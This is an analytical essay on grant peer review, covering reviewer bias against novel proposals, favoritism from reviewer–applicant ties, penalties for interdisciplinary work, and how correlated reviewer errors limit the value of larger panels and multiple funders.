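NIH seems to favor novel work in general, but it also seems slow to support the newest ideas. *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020) used a large set of biomedical papers to measure which kinds of work NIH had supported. Papers with novel ideas were more likely to have NIH funding than less novel papers, but papers that built on very recent ideas were less likely to have it than those that built on older ideas.

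The general preference for novelty may be a side effect of NIH's support for basic science. Packalen and Bhattacharya estimate that the preference would disappear if NIH funded work based on clinical ideas as often as work based on basic science. They also find that NIH has become less likely over several decades to support work based on the latest advances. Reviewers may have become more cautious, but grantees have also become older. *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, notes that the median age of NIH grantees rose from the thirties in the 1980s to the mid-forties, and that younger scientists are more likely to try new ideas.

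Published papers cannot show what reviewers rejected. A scientist who reads about a new technique in January, applies for a grant in June and receives the money a year later cannot publish funded work on it until after the money arrives. Someone who already has a suitable laboratory can publish sooner without a dedicated grant. So very recent ideas would appear mostly in papers without NIH funding, even if reviewers treated them fairly.

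The clearest evidence against a general dislike of novelty comes from journals. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. Manuscripts that cited more atypical combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted, even among those that reviewers were equally enthusiastic about. An earlier version (2021) found that reviewers at the top journal in the sample neither favored nor penalized novelty, while its editors strongly favored it among manuscripts of similar quality.

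This is more compatible with the grant studies than it may seem. Teplitskiy and his colleagues measured atypicality, which also had a smaller penalty at the ERC. Journal reviewers judge finished work, and many failed ideas never become manuscripts. So the same attitude towards novelty could lead a reviewer to welcome novel papers but mark down novel proposals.

Journals don't always welcome novel work either. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process evidence from 700 thousand of publications* (2022) describes research by Liang, Mao and Li in which more novel papers took longer to get through the journals' handling process. Perhaps editors had trouble finding suitable reviewers, or reviewers asked for more evidence. Researchers whose papers are delayed still publish, but a slightly lower score can leave a grant applicant with no funding.

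The editors' preference for novelty suggests that a funder could give staff more freedom to depart from reviewers' scores, as ARPA-E does. But staff may be cautious too. In one program, NSF let its program officers award small grants for risky research without outside review. An evaluation by Wagner and Alexander (2013), cited by Veugelers and her colleagues, found that the officers routinely spent only a small percentage of the money available, although a number of the projects they funded had transformative results.

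### Mistakes, correct forecasts and dislike of risk

A low score for a novel proposal can be justified. Suppose a conventional project is certain to produce 10 units of benefit, while a novel one would produce 200 units if it worked and nothing if it failed. The novel project has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 5 per cent.

- If its chance is 2 per cent and reviewers know this, they are right to score it lower.
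- If its chance is 10 per cent but reviewers think it is 2 per cent, they have misjudged its quality.
- If its chance is 10 per cent and reviewers know this, but still prefer the conventional project because the novel one will probably fail, they dislike risk.

These cases call for different remedies. Better information could correct a misjudgment but would not persuade a reviewer who dislikes risk. If reviewers are correctly predicting that novel proposals will fail, a funder that raised all of those proposals' scores would waste money.

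Evaluators in the medical school experiment also rated each proposal's feasibility. In the 2012 analysis, when the researchers compared proposals that an evaluator considered equally feasible, the novelty penalty fell by 23 per cent. This suggests that doubts about feasibility explain a minority of the penalty. The true share could be higher or lower, because a single rating captures an evaluator's doubts only roughly, and an evaluator who already disliked a proposal may have called it infeasible for that reason. The figure also doesn't show whether the doubts were justified.

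One way to check reviewers' forecasts is to see how novel research turns out. *Bias against novelty in science* found that novel papers received more citations on average than other papers, but that their citations varied more. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among both the most cited and the least cited.

On this evidence, reviewers would be wrong to expect novel work to do worse on average, but the evidence covers only published papers and so leaves out projects that produced nothing to publish. If novel papers received 20 per cent more citations than conventional ones, but only 70 per cent of novel projects led to a paper compared with 90 per cent of conventional projects, the average novel project would receive slightly fewer citations (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, against 0.9). For patents, by contrast, Boudreau and colleagues report that Fleming (2001) found novel combinations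 of technologies to be less successful on average, but more variable, and that they accounted for a disproportionate share of breakthroughs.

Novel papers also collect their citations late. Over the short periods that evaluators often use, they are less likely than other papers to be among the most cited. Moderately novel papers have a clearly better chance of reaching that group only when citations are counted over at least nine years. Many of the citations to novel papers come from other fields, while their own fields do not cite them unusually often. Reviewers can therefore unintentionally underestimate novel work if they judge an applicant by the last few years of citations, or if they all come from one discipline.

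The same delay affects tests of whether review works. Wang's comparison of golden tickets with average scores counted citations over two or three years, which may be too short to show the value of the most original papers. A funder that checks its reviewers against early citations has the same problem.

Boudreau and his colleagues favor the explanation that evaluators give novel proposals lower scores because they misjudge them. They argue that experts use existing knowledge to understand new ideas, and make mistakes when that knowledge does not apply. They also doubt that dislike of uncertainty explains the scores, because evaluators would then have marked down proposals far from their own expertise, but they gave those proposals higher scores.

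That argument is not decisive, because an evaluator who knows little about a field may not notice how uncertain a proposal is, and so may have no reason to mark it down. The experiment had no measure of what the projects would have achieved, so the researchers could not tell a mistaken low score from a correct one. They acknowledge that novel proposals may have been worse on average.

There is some direct evidence that reviewers dislike risk. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, cite interviews and other work with German scientists by Barlösius, Paruschke and Philipps (2023) to argue that panels may reject risky projects as a potential waste of money. They suggest that journals review a study's plan before a funder considers it. Reviewers who judge only whether the methods are sound would not have to worry about wasting a grant, and might be more willing to support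 an unusual project. This would help projects that reviewers consider risky, but not those whose methods are so new that reviewers mistakenly think them unsound.

The funder's attitude to failure may matter as much as the reviewers'. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, with similar scientists who had NIH grants. The institute supports people for longer, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its investigators used more novel keywords and produced more highly successful papers, but also more flops. If the same willingness to take chances produces both, a funder that tries to avoid flops will also lose some of the successes.

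The study cannot show how much of this came from the institute's long, flexible grants. The institute may have chosen people who would have taken more risks anyway, even though the researchers matched them to similar NIH scientists. The ERC also gives long, generous grants, but Veugelers and her colleagues found no general increase in highly novel papers among its grantees compared with unsuccessful applicants.

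### Ideas that applicants never submit

Applicants who expect reviewers to penalize novelty may tone down their ideas or choose safer ones before applying. Bornmann and Schweiger warn that researchers who tailor their questions to a funder's perceived preferences can make a whole field's work more alike. These changes are hard to measure because funders do not receive the original ideas.

The ERC study provides indirect evidence. Among early-career applicants who reached the second stage, the winners were slightly more likely to publish highly novel papers in the next five years than before, while the losers became less likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that funders don't reward risk and were preparing to apply again. About 37 per cent of failed applicants for the ERC's starting grants reapply.

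Losing the money could also explain the decline, if novel work costs more or takes longer. But the losers cut back on the most novel 1 per cent of papers and not on the most novel 5 per cent. This fits the researchers' interpretation slightly better, because the penalty in selection was also greatest at the extreme. The evidence is still thin, since the decline among the losers was only marginally significant by itself and the researchers did not find the same pattern among established scientists.

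Novel scientists do not seem to avoid applying. In Switzerland, 17 per cent of SINERGIA applicants were novel, compared with 5 per cent of scientists who did not apply. Much of this gap reflects the applicants' longer records, but after adjusting for record length, Ayoubi and colleagues still found that novel scientists were about 15 per cent more likely to apply. A program that advertises for breakthrough research may attract people who would not apply for an ordinary grant. Novel scientists may also submit their safer ideas, which a study of their past papers would not detect.

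Grant review is only one of the pressures on applicants. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that junior scientists were less likely to become the head of a laboratory if they worked on genes that had received little attention. A young researcher might therefore choose a well-known gene even if grant reviewers had no preference.

If applicants do hold back, studies of review scores will underestimate how many novel projects the system loses. Suppose 20 researchers have highly novel ideas, and four of those ideas would win grants if reviewers treated them like any others. If reviewers' dislike of novelty halves the success rate from 20 to 10 per cent, and half the researchers submit something safer instead, only one of the ten remaining novel proposals wins. Of the three lost projects, reviewers rejected one, and the other two were never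 submitted.

Rejection can also end a line of work permanently. Chubin and Hackett's (1990) survey, which both papers on the medical school experiment cite, found that between a third and a half of scientists whose proposals were rejected stopped pursuing that line of research. Other laboratories may carry on with an idea that many share, but a single funding decision may end work on an idea that only one group is pursuing.

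## How a reviewer's closeness to the work or the applicant changes the score

Critics of peer review often say that reviewers penalize work from outside their field. A proposal can be "out of field" in four ways, and they don't all lower its score:

- The reviewer may know little about the topic, as when a cancer specialist reads a proposal on diabetes.
- The reviewer may have no personal or professional tie to the applicant, such as a shared laboratory or a mutual collaborator.
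- The applicant may be an outsider, without a prestigious institution or a name that people in the field recognise.
- The proposal may combine disciplines, so that no single reviewer is an expert on all of it.

### Distance from the topic

In the experiment at a US medical school, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. At NIH, however, closeness seems to help applicants. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that panel members were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area.

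Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers 93,558 R01 grant applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The average applicant had two related reviewers in a meeting of about 30. NIH bars coauthors and close colleagues from discussing or voting on an application, so the measure mostly captures shared research interests rather than friendship.

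To separate bias from information, Li compared how related reviewers affected weak and strong applications. Bias in favor of a research area should raise the chances of every application in it, while better information should help strong applications and hurt weak ones. The table illustrates this with invented chances of funding.

| | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No related reviewer | 15% | 25% |
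| Related reviewer who is only biased | 20% | 30% |
| Related reviewer who is only better informed | 10% | 30% |
| Related reviewer who is both | 15% | 35% |

In the last row, the two effects cancel for weak applications and add up for strong ones. Favoritism would therefore seem absent to someone who examined only the weak applications, and twice its actual size if they examined only the strong ones.

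Even a higher overall success rate for applications related to a reviewer's work doesn't necessarily show bias. A panel that funds only applications it is confident are excellent may trust a specialist's detailed praise more than a generalist's vague praise. An unbiased specialist would then still raise the success rate of applications in their area.

Li therefore needed a measure of quality that included rejected applications. NIH expects such advanced preliminary results for an R01 that applicants often publish the proposed work even if they are rejected. Li counted later citations to articles that the same applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, which is too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Because NIH's institutes have different budgets, some applications are funded while others with the same score are not. The funded applications had no more citations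 by this measure than the unfunded ones with the same score, so the grant money had apparently not inflated the citation counts.

Another difficulty is that good scientists get more citations, including from the people who review them. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and usually read eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members read one or two and have less influence. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. An applicant cited by two permanent members is therefore probably no better than one cited by two temporary members, but has more influential supporters.

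The average chance of funding was 21.4 per cent. Before any adjustment, it was 3.3 percentage points higher for each additional related permanent member. Adjusting for the applicant's record reduced this difference to 1.5 points. Also holding the total number of related reviewers constant reduced it to about 0.7 points, or 3.1 per cent of the average chance. An application's quality would have to be a quarter of a standard deviation higher to raise its chance by as much. The 0.7 points probably understate the full effect of a related reviewer, because they measure only how much more a related permanent member helps than a related temporary one.

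Related reviewers also made panels better at judging quality. The link between quality and funding was more than 50 per cent stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member. Li estimates that if panels had treated these applicants as unrelated, removing both the favoritism and the reviewers' knowledge, the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3 per cent for the published study. Li describes the benefits of expertise as only "weakly" outweighing the costs of bias.

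The information advantage may not extend to more speculative research. Li's measure of quality relies on work that was nearly finished when reviewers read about it. A specialist may have seen the results at a conference or known that a method had failed elsewhere, but neither kind of knowledge helps much with an idea that nobody has tried.

Several differences between the studies could explain why closeness lowered scores at the medical school but helped applicants at NIH. NIH reviewers knew who had written the proposals, but evaluators at the school did not. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by matching keywords, so an evaluator could count as very close to a proposal while rejecting its whole approach. Li counted reviewers as related if they had cited the applicant, and people tend to cite work they find useful. Li could observe only the panel's final score, because NIH destroys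 individual reviewers' scores after the meeting. A related member might have criticised an application in detail and still convinced the panel that its topic was important.

*Defining the Role of Cognitive Distance in the Peer Review Process* (Wang and Sandström, 2014) distinguishes closeness of topic from closeness of approach. Keynesian and classical economists, for example, study the same questions but take different approaches. Wang and Sandström measured closeness of topic by the words in researchers' titles and abstracts, and closeness of approach by how many references two researchers shared. They applied both measures to a Swedish infection biology competition in which nine of 28 finalists won grants. Six winners worked on topics close to a reviewer's, two shared very few references with any reviewer, and one fell in between. Wang and Sandström suggest that reviewers favor familiar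 work but are also lenient with work they know too little about to criticise. This would reconcile the two larger studies, but nine winners are too few to establish the pattern.

### Ties between reviewer and applicant

The best-known evidence on personal ties comes from *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), which uses the Swedish Medical Research Council's score sheets, obtained after a court ruled that they were public documents. In the 1995 round, 114 people applied for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 for competence, methods and relevance. If an applicant had a tie to a committee member, the council recorded it and did not let that member score the applicant.

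Applicants with a tie still received 0.22 points more for competence than applicants of the same sex with similar publications. Wennerås and Wold convert this advantage into "impact points", where one point equals one paper in a journal with an impact factor of 1. The tie was worth 67 impact points (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 105), or roughly three papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 impact points in total.

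The effect on the final ranking was more modest. The council multiplied the three scores, so an extra 0.22 for competence added about 1.4 points (0.22 × 2.5 × 2.5) for an applicant who scored 2.5 on both methods and relevance. That is roughly 9 per cent of the average final score, which was about 15.5.

Wennerås and Wold conclude that the remaining reviewers raised their scores for a colleague's associates. If so, having the conflicted person leave the room is not enough. But the reviewers may also have known something that publications did not show, such as how much of a joint paper the applicant had written. To distinguish these explanations, Wennerås and Wold would have needed data on how applicants' work turned out, which Li had. Their estimate also depends on only about 14 applicants who had a tie to a reviewer.

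A recent reanalysis gives a further reason for caution. Sandström and Riis (2025) reproduced the original calculations, but the study's more famous result, a large penalty for women, largely disappeared once they allowed for differences between committees and fields (Sandström, *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*). In *Reproducibility*, Sandström (2024) also reports errors in the dataset and concludes that, after adjustment, the scores put men at a disadvantage.

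Wennerås and Wold allowed for some committees being stricter than others, but they treated an impact point as worth the same in every field. Researchers in behavioural and social medicine often published in Swedish journals and report series, which earned few points even when the committee valued them. If applicants with ties were more common in such fields, the same flaw could have produced a false tie bonus. This is less likely because applicants with ties had more impact points on average than other applicants. Sandström's summaries cover gender but not ties, so the tie bonus still needs a separate test. Wang and Sandström cite a Swedish follow-up, ten years after the original study, which concluded that nepotism had persisted.

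Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had medium-sized language models score 142 proposals from the same council's files, without the applicants' personal details. The models' scores correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.22 on average and 0.33 at best. When two human panels had scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, although there were only 26 such cases. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that reviewers in a small national community may have drawn on what they already knew about the applicants. But the reviewers also had CVs, and may have understood the proposals better than these models did.

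Journal data show that reviewers can favor people they have never worked with. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The sociology of scientific validity*, studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*. They measured closeness by the number of steps between reviewer and author in the coauthor network, where a coauthor is one step away and a coauthor's coauthor is two. For each step closer, reviewers gave about 0.11 points more on a scale from 1 to 4. A reviewer two steps away would therefore score a paper about 0.22 points higher than a reviewer four steps away.

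*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether a study is scientifically valid, not whether it is important, so a preference for one's own topic should have mattered little. Distant reviewers also gave better scores than very distant ones, though neither group had much to gain from helping the authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues infer that much of the difference comes from disagreement between schools of thought about what counts as sound research. If they are right, excluding coauthors and friends would not remove most of the problem. Editors did not assign reviewers at random, though, so part of the pattern could come from which manuscripts they sent to whom.

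Older studies support this explanation. Wang and Sandström cite an experiment in which Mahoney (1977) found that reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. They also cite Travis and Collins (1991), who observed the committees of a British research council and used the term "cognitive particularism" for favoring people who share one's view of the field. Travis and Collins did not establish how common this was or how much damage it did.

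### Applicants without standing in the field

An outsider may work on exactly the reviewer's topic and still be at a disadvantage. Testing for this requires comparing outsiders and insiders whose work is equally good. *Bias at the Borderline* does this for papers at ICLR, an AI conference. Reviewers there score papers without seeing the authors' names, and an area chair decides on those near the cutoff.

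Among these borderline papers, area chairs accepted those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 points when authors had posted a preprint revealing their identities, and 0.2 points when they had not. The difference came mainly from the area chairs' decisions rather than the reviewers' scores.

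If area chairs demanded more from outsiders, they would accept only outsiders' best papers, which should later do better than insiders' accepted papers. Outsiders' rejected papers should also do better than insiders' rejected papers, because some of them would have deserved acceptance. The researchers looked for both signs in citations, measures of originality and, for rejected papers, the prestige of the venue that eventually published them. They found no reliable evidence that area chairs held outsiders to a higher standard.

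This result is consistent with area chairs using prestige as a clue to quality. Suppose outsiders' papers are slightly weaker on average than insiders' papers with the same score. An area chair who marks them all down by the right amount will be correct on average, and the later results of the two groups will look equal. But an outsider with an unusually strong paper will lose out to an insider whose paper is just as good, because the area chair judged the papers partly by their authors' institutions.

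Grant reviewers usually see the applicant's name, so prestige could affect their scores more than it affects reviews at a conference that tries to hide names. The reviewers in Forscher's study also agreed most when scoring the investigator, so applicants without a known record may have to rely more on the parts of a proposal that reviewers agree on less.

### Proposals that combine fields

Bromham and her colleagues found that Australian proposals were less likely to win funding if they combined more distant fields. Applicants to the Australian Research Council's Discovery program list their project's fields and how much of the project belongs to each. The researchers counted a proposal as more interdisciplinary if it was spread more evenly across its fields and if those fields were further apart on a tree of disciplines. For example, a project in cell biology and genetics would count as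 less interdisciplinary than one in cell biology and law. More interdisciplinary proposals still did worse after the researchers adjusted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

At the medical school, reviewers gave higher scores when they were less familiar with the topic. Each reviewer of a mixed proposal is unfamiliar with part of it, so if the same was true in Australia, mixed proposals should have done better there. They did worse, so something else must have outweighed any leniency.

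One possibility is that mixed proposals have to satisfy more standards. Suppose each reviewer finds a serious objection to half of all proposals. If two reviewers from the same field object to the same ones, half escape serious criticism. If the reviewers come from different fields and their objections are unrelated, only a quarter do. Panel composition may add to the problem. Wang and Sandström point out that a standing committee of six or seven people cannot include every research tradition, so a proposal on the boundary between two may have nobody to argue for it.

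Mixed projects may also be harder to carry out well. Bromham and her colleagues compared funding success rates but didn't measure what the projects later achieved, so their study cannot show how much of the difference was deserved.

### How closeness can both raise and lower scores

Reviewers who are closer to a proposal can see more of its flaws, which tends to lower their scores. But they are also more likely to share its assumptions and trust the applicant, which tends to raise their scores. The table shows what this explanation predicts.

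| | Reviewer shares the approach or trusts the applicant | Reviewer does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the topic well | Sees the flaws, but expects the applicant to fix them | Sees the flaws and has little reason to excuse them |
| Knows the topic poorly | Is generous without being able to check the details | Misses many flaws, but has no special reason for enthusiasm |

An expert from a rival school should be the harshest reviewer, and a friend from another specialty should be the most generous. The medical school experiment mostly compares the top and bottom cells of the right-hand column, because evaluators could not identify the applicants, although some evaluators surely shared an applicant's approach. Li's related reviewers belong mainly in the top left cell. The Swedish reviewers who scored a colleague's associates could have been in either cell on the left.

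This explanation fits the main findings, but none of these studies tested all four combinations on the same proposals. A funder could test them by separately recording each reviewer's knowledge of the topic, opinion of the approach and ties to the applicant. Most conflict-of-interest forms cover only ties.

### When reviewers know most of the applicants

In a small field, most applicants may have a tie to at least one reviewer. A bonus that goes to nearly everyone has little effect on their ranking against one another, but it puts the few unknown applicants at a greater disadvantage. The next table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, that being known adds 0.3 standard deviations to a score, and that the funder supports the top fifth of applicants. Without the bonus, known and unknown applicants would both have a 20 per cent chance of funding on average.

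| Share of applicants whom reviewers know | Chance for known applicants | Chance for unknown applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 19% |
| 90% | 21% | 13% |

Unknown applicants lose about a third of their chances when reviewers know nearly everyone else, even though the advantage of being known is then hard to notice. The advantage is easier to see when reviewers know few applicants, but the others lose only about one point each. A funder that checks for favoritism by looking only at its successful applicants would miss the harm to unknown applicants in a field where reviewers know nearly everyone, because nearly all the successful ones would have ties to reviewers even without favoritism.

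Recusing the reviewer with the closest tie would probably not remove the bonus. In Sweden the other committee members still gave applicants with ties higher scores, and at *PLOS ONE* the preference extended well beyond direct collaborators. The Swedish evidence is weak by itself, but the *PLOS ONE* result is consistent with it. NIH can replace one specialist with another from a large pool, but a small field that excluded every related reviewer might have to use people who cannot judge the work. The loss in quality could then exceed Li's 3 per cent.

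We can only guess how much larger it would be. Li's average applicant had two related reviewers among 30, and results from such panels don't show what happens when nearly every reviewer is related to nearly every applicant. It is also unclear whether reviewers in such a group would be more trusting or more critical. People who know one another well may overlook flaws, but they may also compete for the same money, and Li notes that reviewers could be biased against related applicants they see as competitors.

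The effect on people who never apply is even harder to measure. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li argues that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Li also told the American Economic Association that students from minority groups or rural institutions might avoid a field that looks "clubby". A funder in such a field could find that its few unknown applicants really were weaker on average, and take this as a reason to keep trusting the people it already knew.

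## Why errors are shared in a small pool of reviewers

When reviewers make mistakes independently, each funder rejects some good ideas and backs some weak ones, but the mistakes differ between funders, so their money is spread over many lines of research. If reviewers share a mistake, every funder rejects the same ideas, and an applicant gains nothing by applying to another funder. Shared mistakes are more likely in a small, closely connected pool of reviewers, and averaging more of their scores does little to correct the problem.

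### What an extra reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer's score equals a proposal's true merit plus an error. Across many proposals the errors have a variance of s², and any two reviewers' errors correlate at ρ (rho). To find the variance of the average error of n reviewers, we add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs²:

$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

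Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With ρ = 0.3, twelve reviewers reduce the variance to 0.36 of a single reviewer's, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 0.3.

Fully independent reviewers would need no such correction, since the average of m of them has an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

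$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Twelve reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 12/4.3, or about 2.8, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers raises this effective number toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

| Actual reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
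| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.1 give more information than any number of reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind for information sources in general and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

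The ceiling applies to adding more reviewers of the same kind. If twelve reviewers fall into three independent groups of four, and members of a group always make the same error, their average is worth exactly three independent reviewers. Adding a thirteenth reviewer from one of these groups lowers that to 2.96, because that group now has too much weight. If the thirteenth reviewer is just as accurate but comes from outside all three groups, the figure rises to 3.45.

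### Why agreement cannot settle the matter

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between reviewers' errors, not between their scores, which are also correlated when reviewers recognise the same merits. The next table shows three invented panels, each with a single-reviewer ICC of 0.34, the value for the full sample of NIH applications.

| | No shared error | Some shared error | Only shared error |
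|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in scores due to real merit | 34% | 14% | 0% |
| Due to shared error | 0% | 20% | 34% |
| Due to individual error | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| ICC for one reviewer | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Apparent reliability of 12 reviewers' average | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Error correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Effective number of reviewers | 12 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Correlation of the average with real merit | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0 |

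A funder with only the scores could not tell these panels apart. It would compute a reliability of 0.86 for each, although the first panel is excellent and the third is useless. Measuring ρ requires knowing the right answers, which nobody knows for grant proposals.

Researchers who use language models as judges can measure shared errors because they can choose questions with trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Across 1,000 items the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from nine independent judges who all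 agreed. Giving more accurate models more weight hardly helped.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. The comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake made by most of the 100 people would have counted as the right answer.

Skilled reviewers from different organisations can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three companies' models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five much weaker models to a group of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per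 cent. The group of three models from different companies was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent. An outsider's vote is useful if it is both independent and reasonably well informed, and a funder that recruits for independence alone may lose more in competence than it gains in independence.

The figures for language models don't apply to people, but they show that a group can be accurate, nearly unanimous and varied in its affiliations, yet contain very little independent judgment.

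### Five funders and one agenda

Correlated errors also matter when each funder decides alone, without averaging. Suppose the five funders in the earlier example, who each back a proposal with a probability of 0.2, are choosing among 100 equally promising research agendas. They will make about 100 grants in total whether or not their opinions are correlated. If they judge independently, about 67 agendas will receive at least one grant. If they always agree, 20 agendas will receive five grants each and the other 80 will receive none.

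Real funders would fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that opinions are normally distributed and that any two funders' opinions of these agendas have the correlation shown.

| Correlation between funders | Chance of at least one backer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 1 | 20% |

A moderate correlation between funders' judgments matters less here than it would if their opinions were averaged, because an agenda needs only one funder to back it when the others don't. With a correlation of 0.3, five funders give an agenda about the same chance of funding as 3.7 independent funders would, while an average of their five opinions would be only as informative as an average of 2.3 independent ones.

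Reapplying also helps when a rejection was due to noise, but not when reviewers share a lasting error. An unlucky applicant can apply again and get different reviewers, and five independent attempts at one funder give the same 67 per cent chance of funding as one attempt at each of five funders. But if all the reviewers reject the agenda's starting assumption, the fifth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Meanwhile, the agenda produces no results that might change their minds and no trained researchers who might later become reviewers.

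All this assumes that the agendas are worth funding. If 90 of the 100 were worthless, independent funders would fund about 60 of those, while funders who all correctly rated them low would save the money. Correlation between funders' decisions is harmful to the extent that it comes from shared error.

### Projects that do harm

By the same arithmetic, dangerous projects have a better chance of finding a backer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers initiatives that any one of several well-meaning actors can carry out alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. An actor who overrates the initiative will go ahead even if all the others correctly think it harmful. If each of N actors has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five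 funders and p = 0.2, that is again 67 per cent.

This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. In Bostrom and his colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A project with a true value of −1 looks good to a given actor 16 per cent of the time, but to at least one of five actors 58 per cent of the time. The highest estimate decides what happens, and it tends to be further above the true value in a larger group, even though the average estimate tends to be closer to it.

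They point out that the reverse problem arises when any one actor can block a good project. Funders have this problem if they treat one another's rejections as disqualifying. If each of five funders would independently approve a sound project 80 per cent of the time, but a single rejection rules it out with all of them, its chance of being funded falls to 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom and his colleagues propose that actors in this position share what they know, demand a higher estimated value before acting, or hold a majority vote. Under a majority vote, a harmful project that each of five independent funders would back with a probability of 0.2 would go ahead only 6 per cent of the time, but so would a good agenda that each funder was equally unlikely to back. A rule that makes funders conform cannot protect a field from reckless projects without also blocking sound ones that most funders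 underrate.

Bostrom and his colleagues also concede that it's unclear whether conformity would have done more good than harm in the past, since mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. They suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than those who failed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes up the concession.

For a funder, the choice between one shared judgment and several independent ones depends mainly on how much damage a bad project can do. Most unsuccessful research wastes its grant and harms nobody else. Suppose one unconventional project in 20 is actively harmful, and funders cannot tell it from the 19 good ones. Replacing one shared judgment with five independent ones raises every project's chance of finding a backer by 47 percentage points. The change is worth making unless the harmful project does more than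 19 times as much damage as a good project does good. If each funder would back a harmful project only 2 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 120 times.

Some alignment projects could plausibly pass even that threshold, for instance by making a dangerous capability easier to build. For these, funders could judge merit independently but consult one another about danger. Bostrom and his colleagues describe a precedent in which a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing them, while remaining free to disagree about the quality of other papers.

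### Where shared errors come from

Reviewers who trained in the same few groups learn the same standards, including any mistaken ones. This may partly explain why *PLOS ONE* reviewers favored authors close to them in the coauthor network. If a funder recruits its reviewers from its past grantees, they will apply those standards to the next applicants.

Reviewers can also make the same error without sharing any training. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between judges and find that a central factor is how correlated the judges' cues are. One reviewer may look mainly at an applicant's publications, another at the institution and a third at how fluently the proposal is written. If applicants from well-known laboratories tend to do well on all three, the reviewers will favor the same people despite using different criteria. They will also underrate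 the same people, such as a self-taught researcher with a good idea and none of the usual signs of quality.

Evaluators can also share errors because they rely on the same reference, for example when five of them telephone one senior researcher about an applicant. A funder that treated their evaluations as independent would count the senior researcher's opinion five times. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should weigh experts whose opinions depend on shared information. In a simple case, each evaluator gives equal weight to the reference and to their own reading of the proposal, and the two are equally error-prone. The evaluators' errors then correlate at 0.5, so however many evaluators there are, they provide no more information than two independent reviewers.

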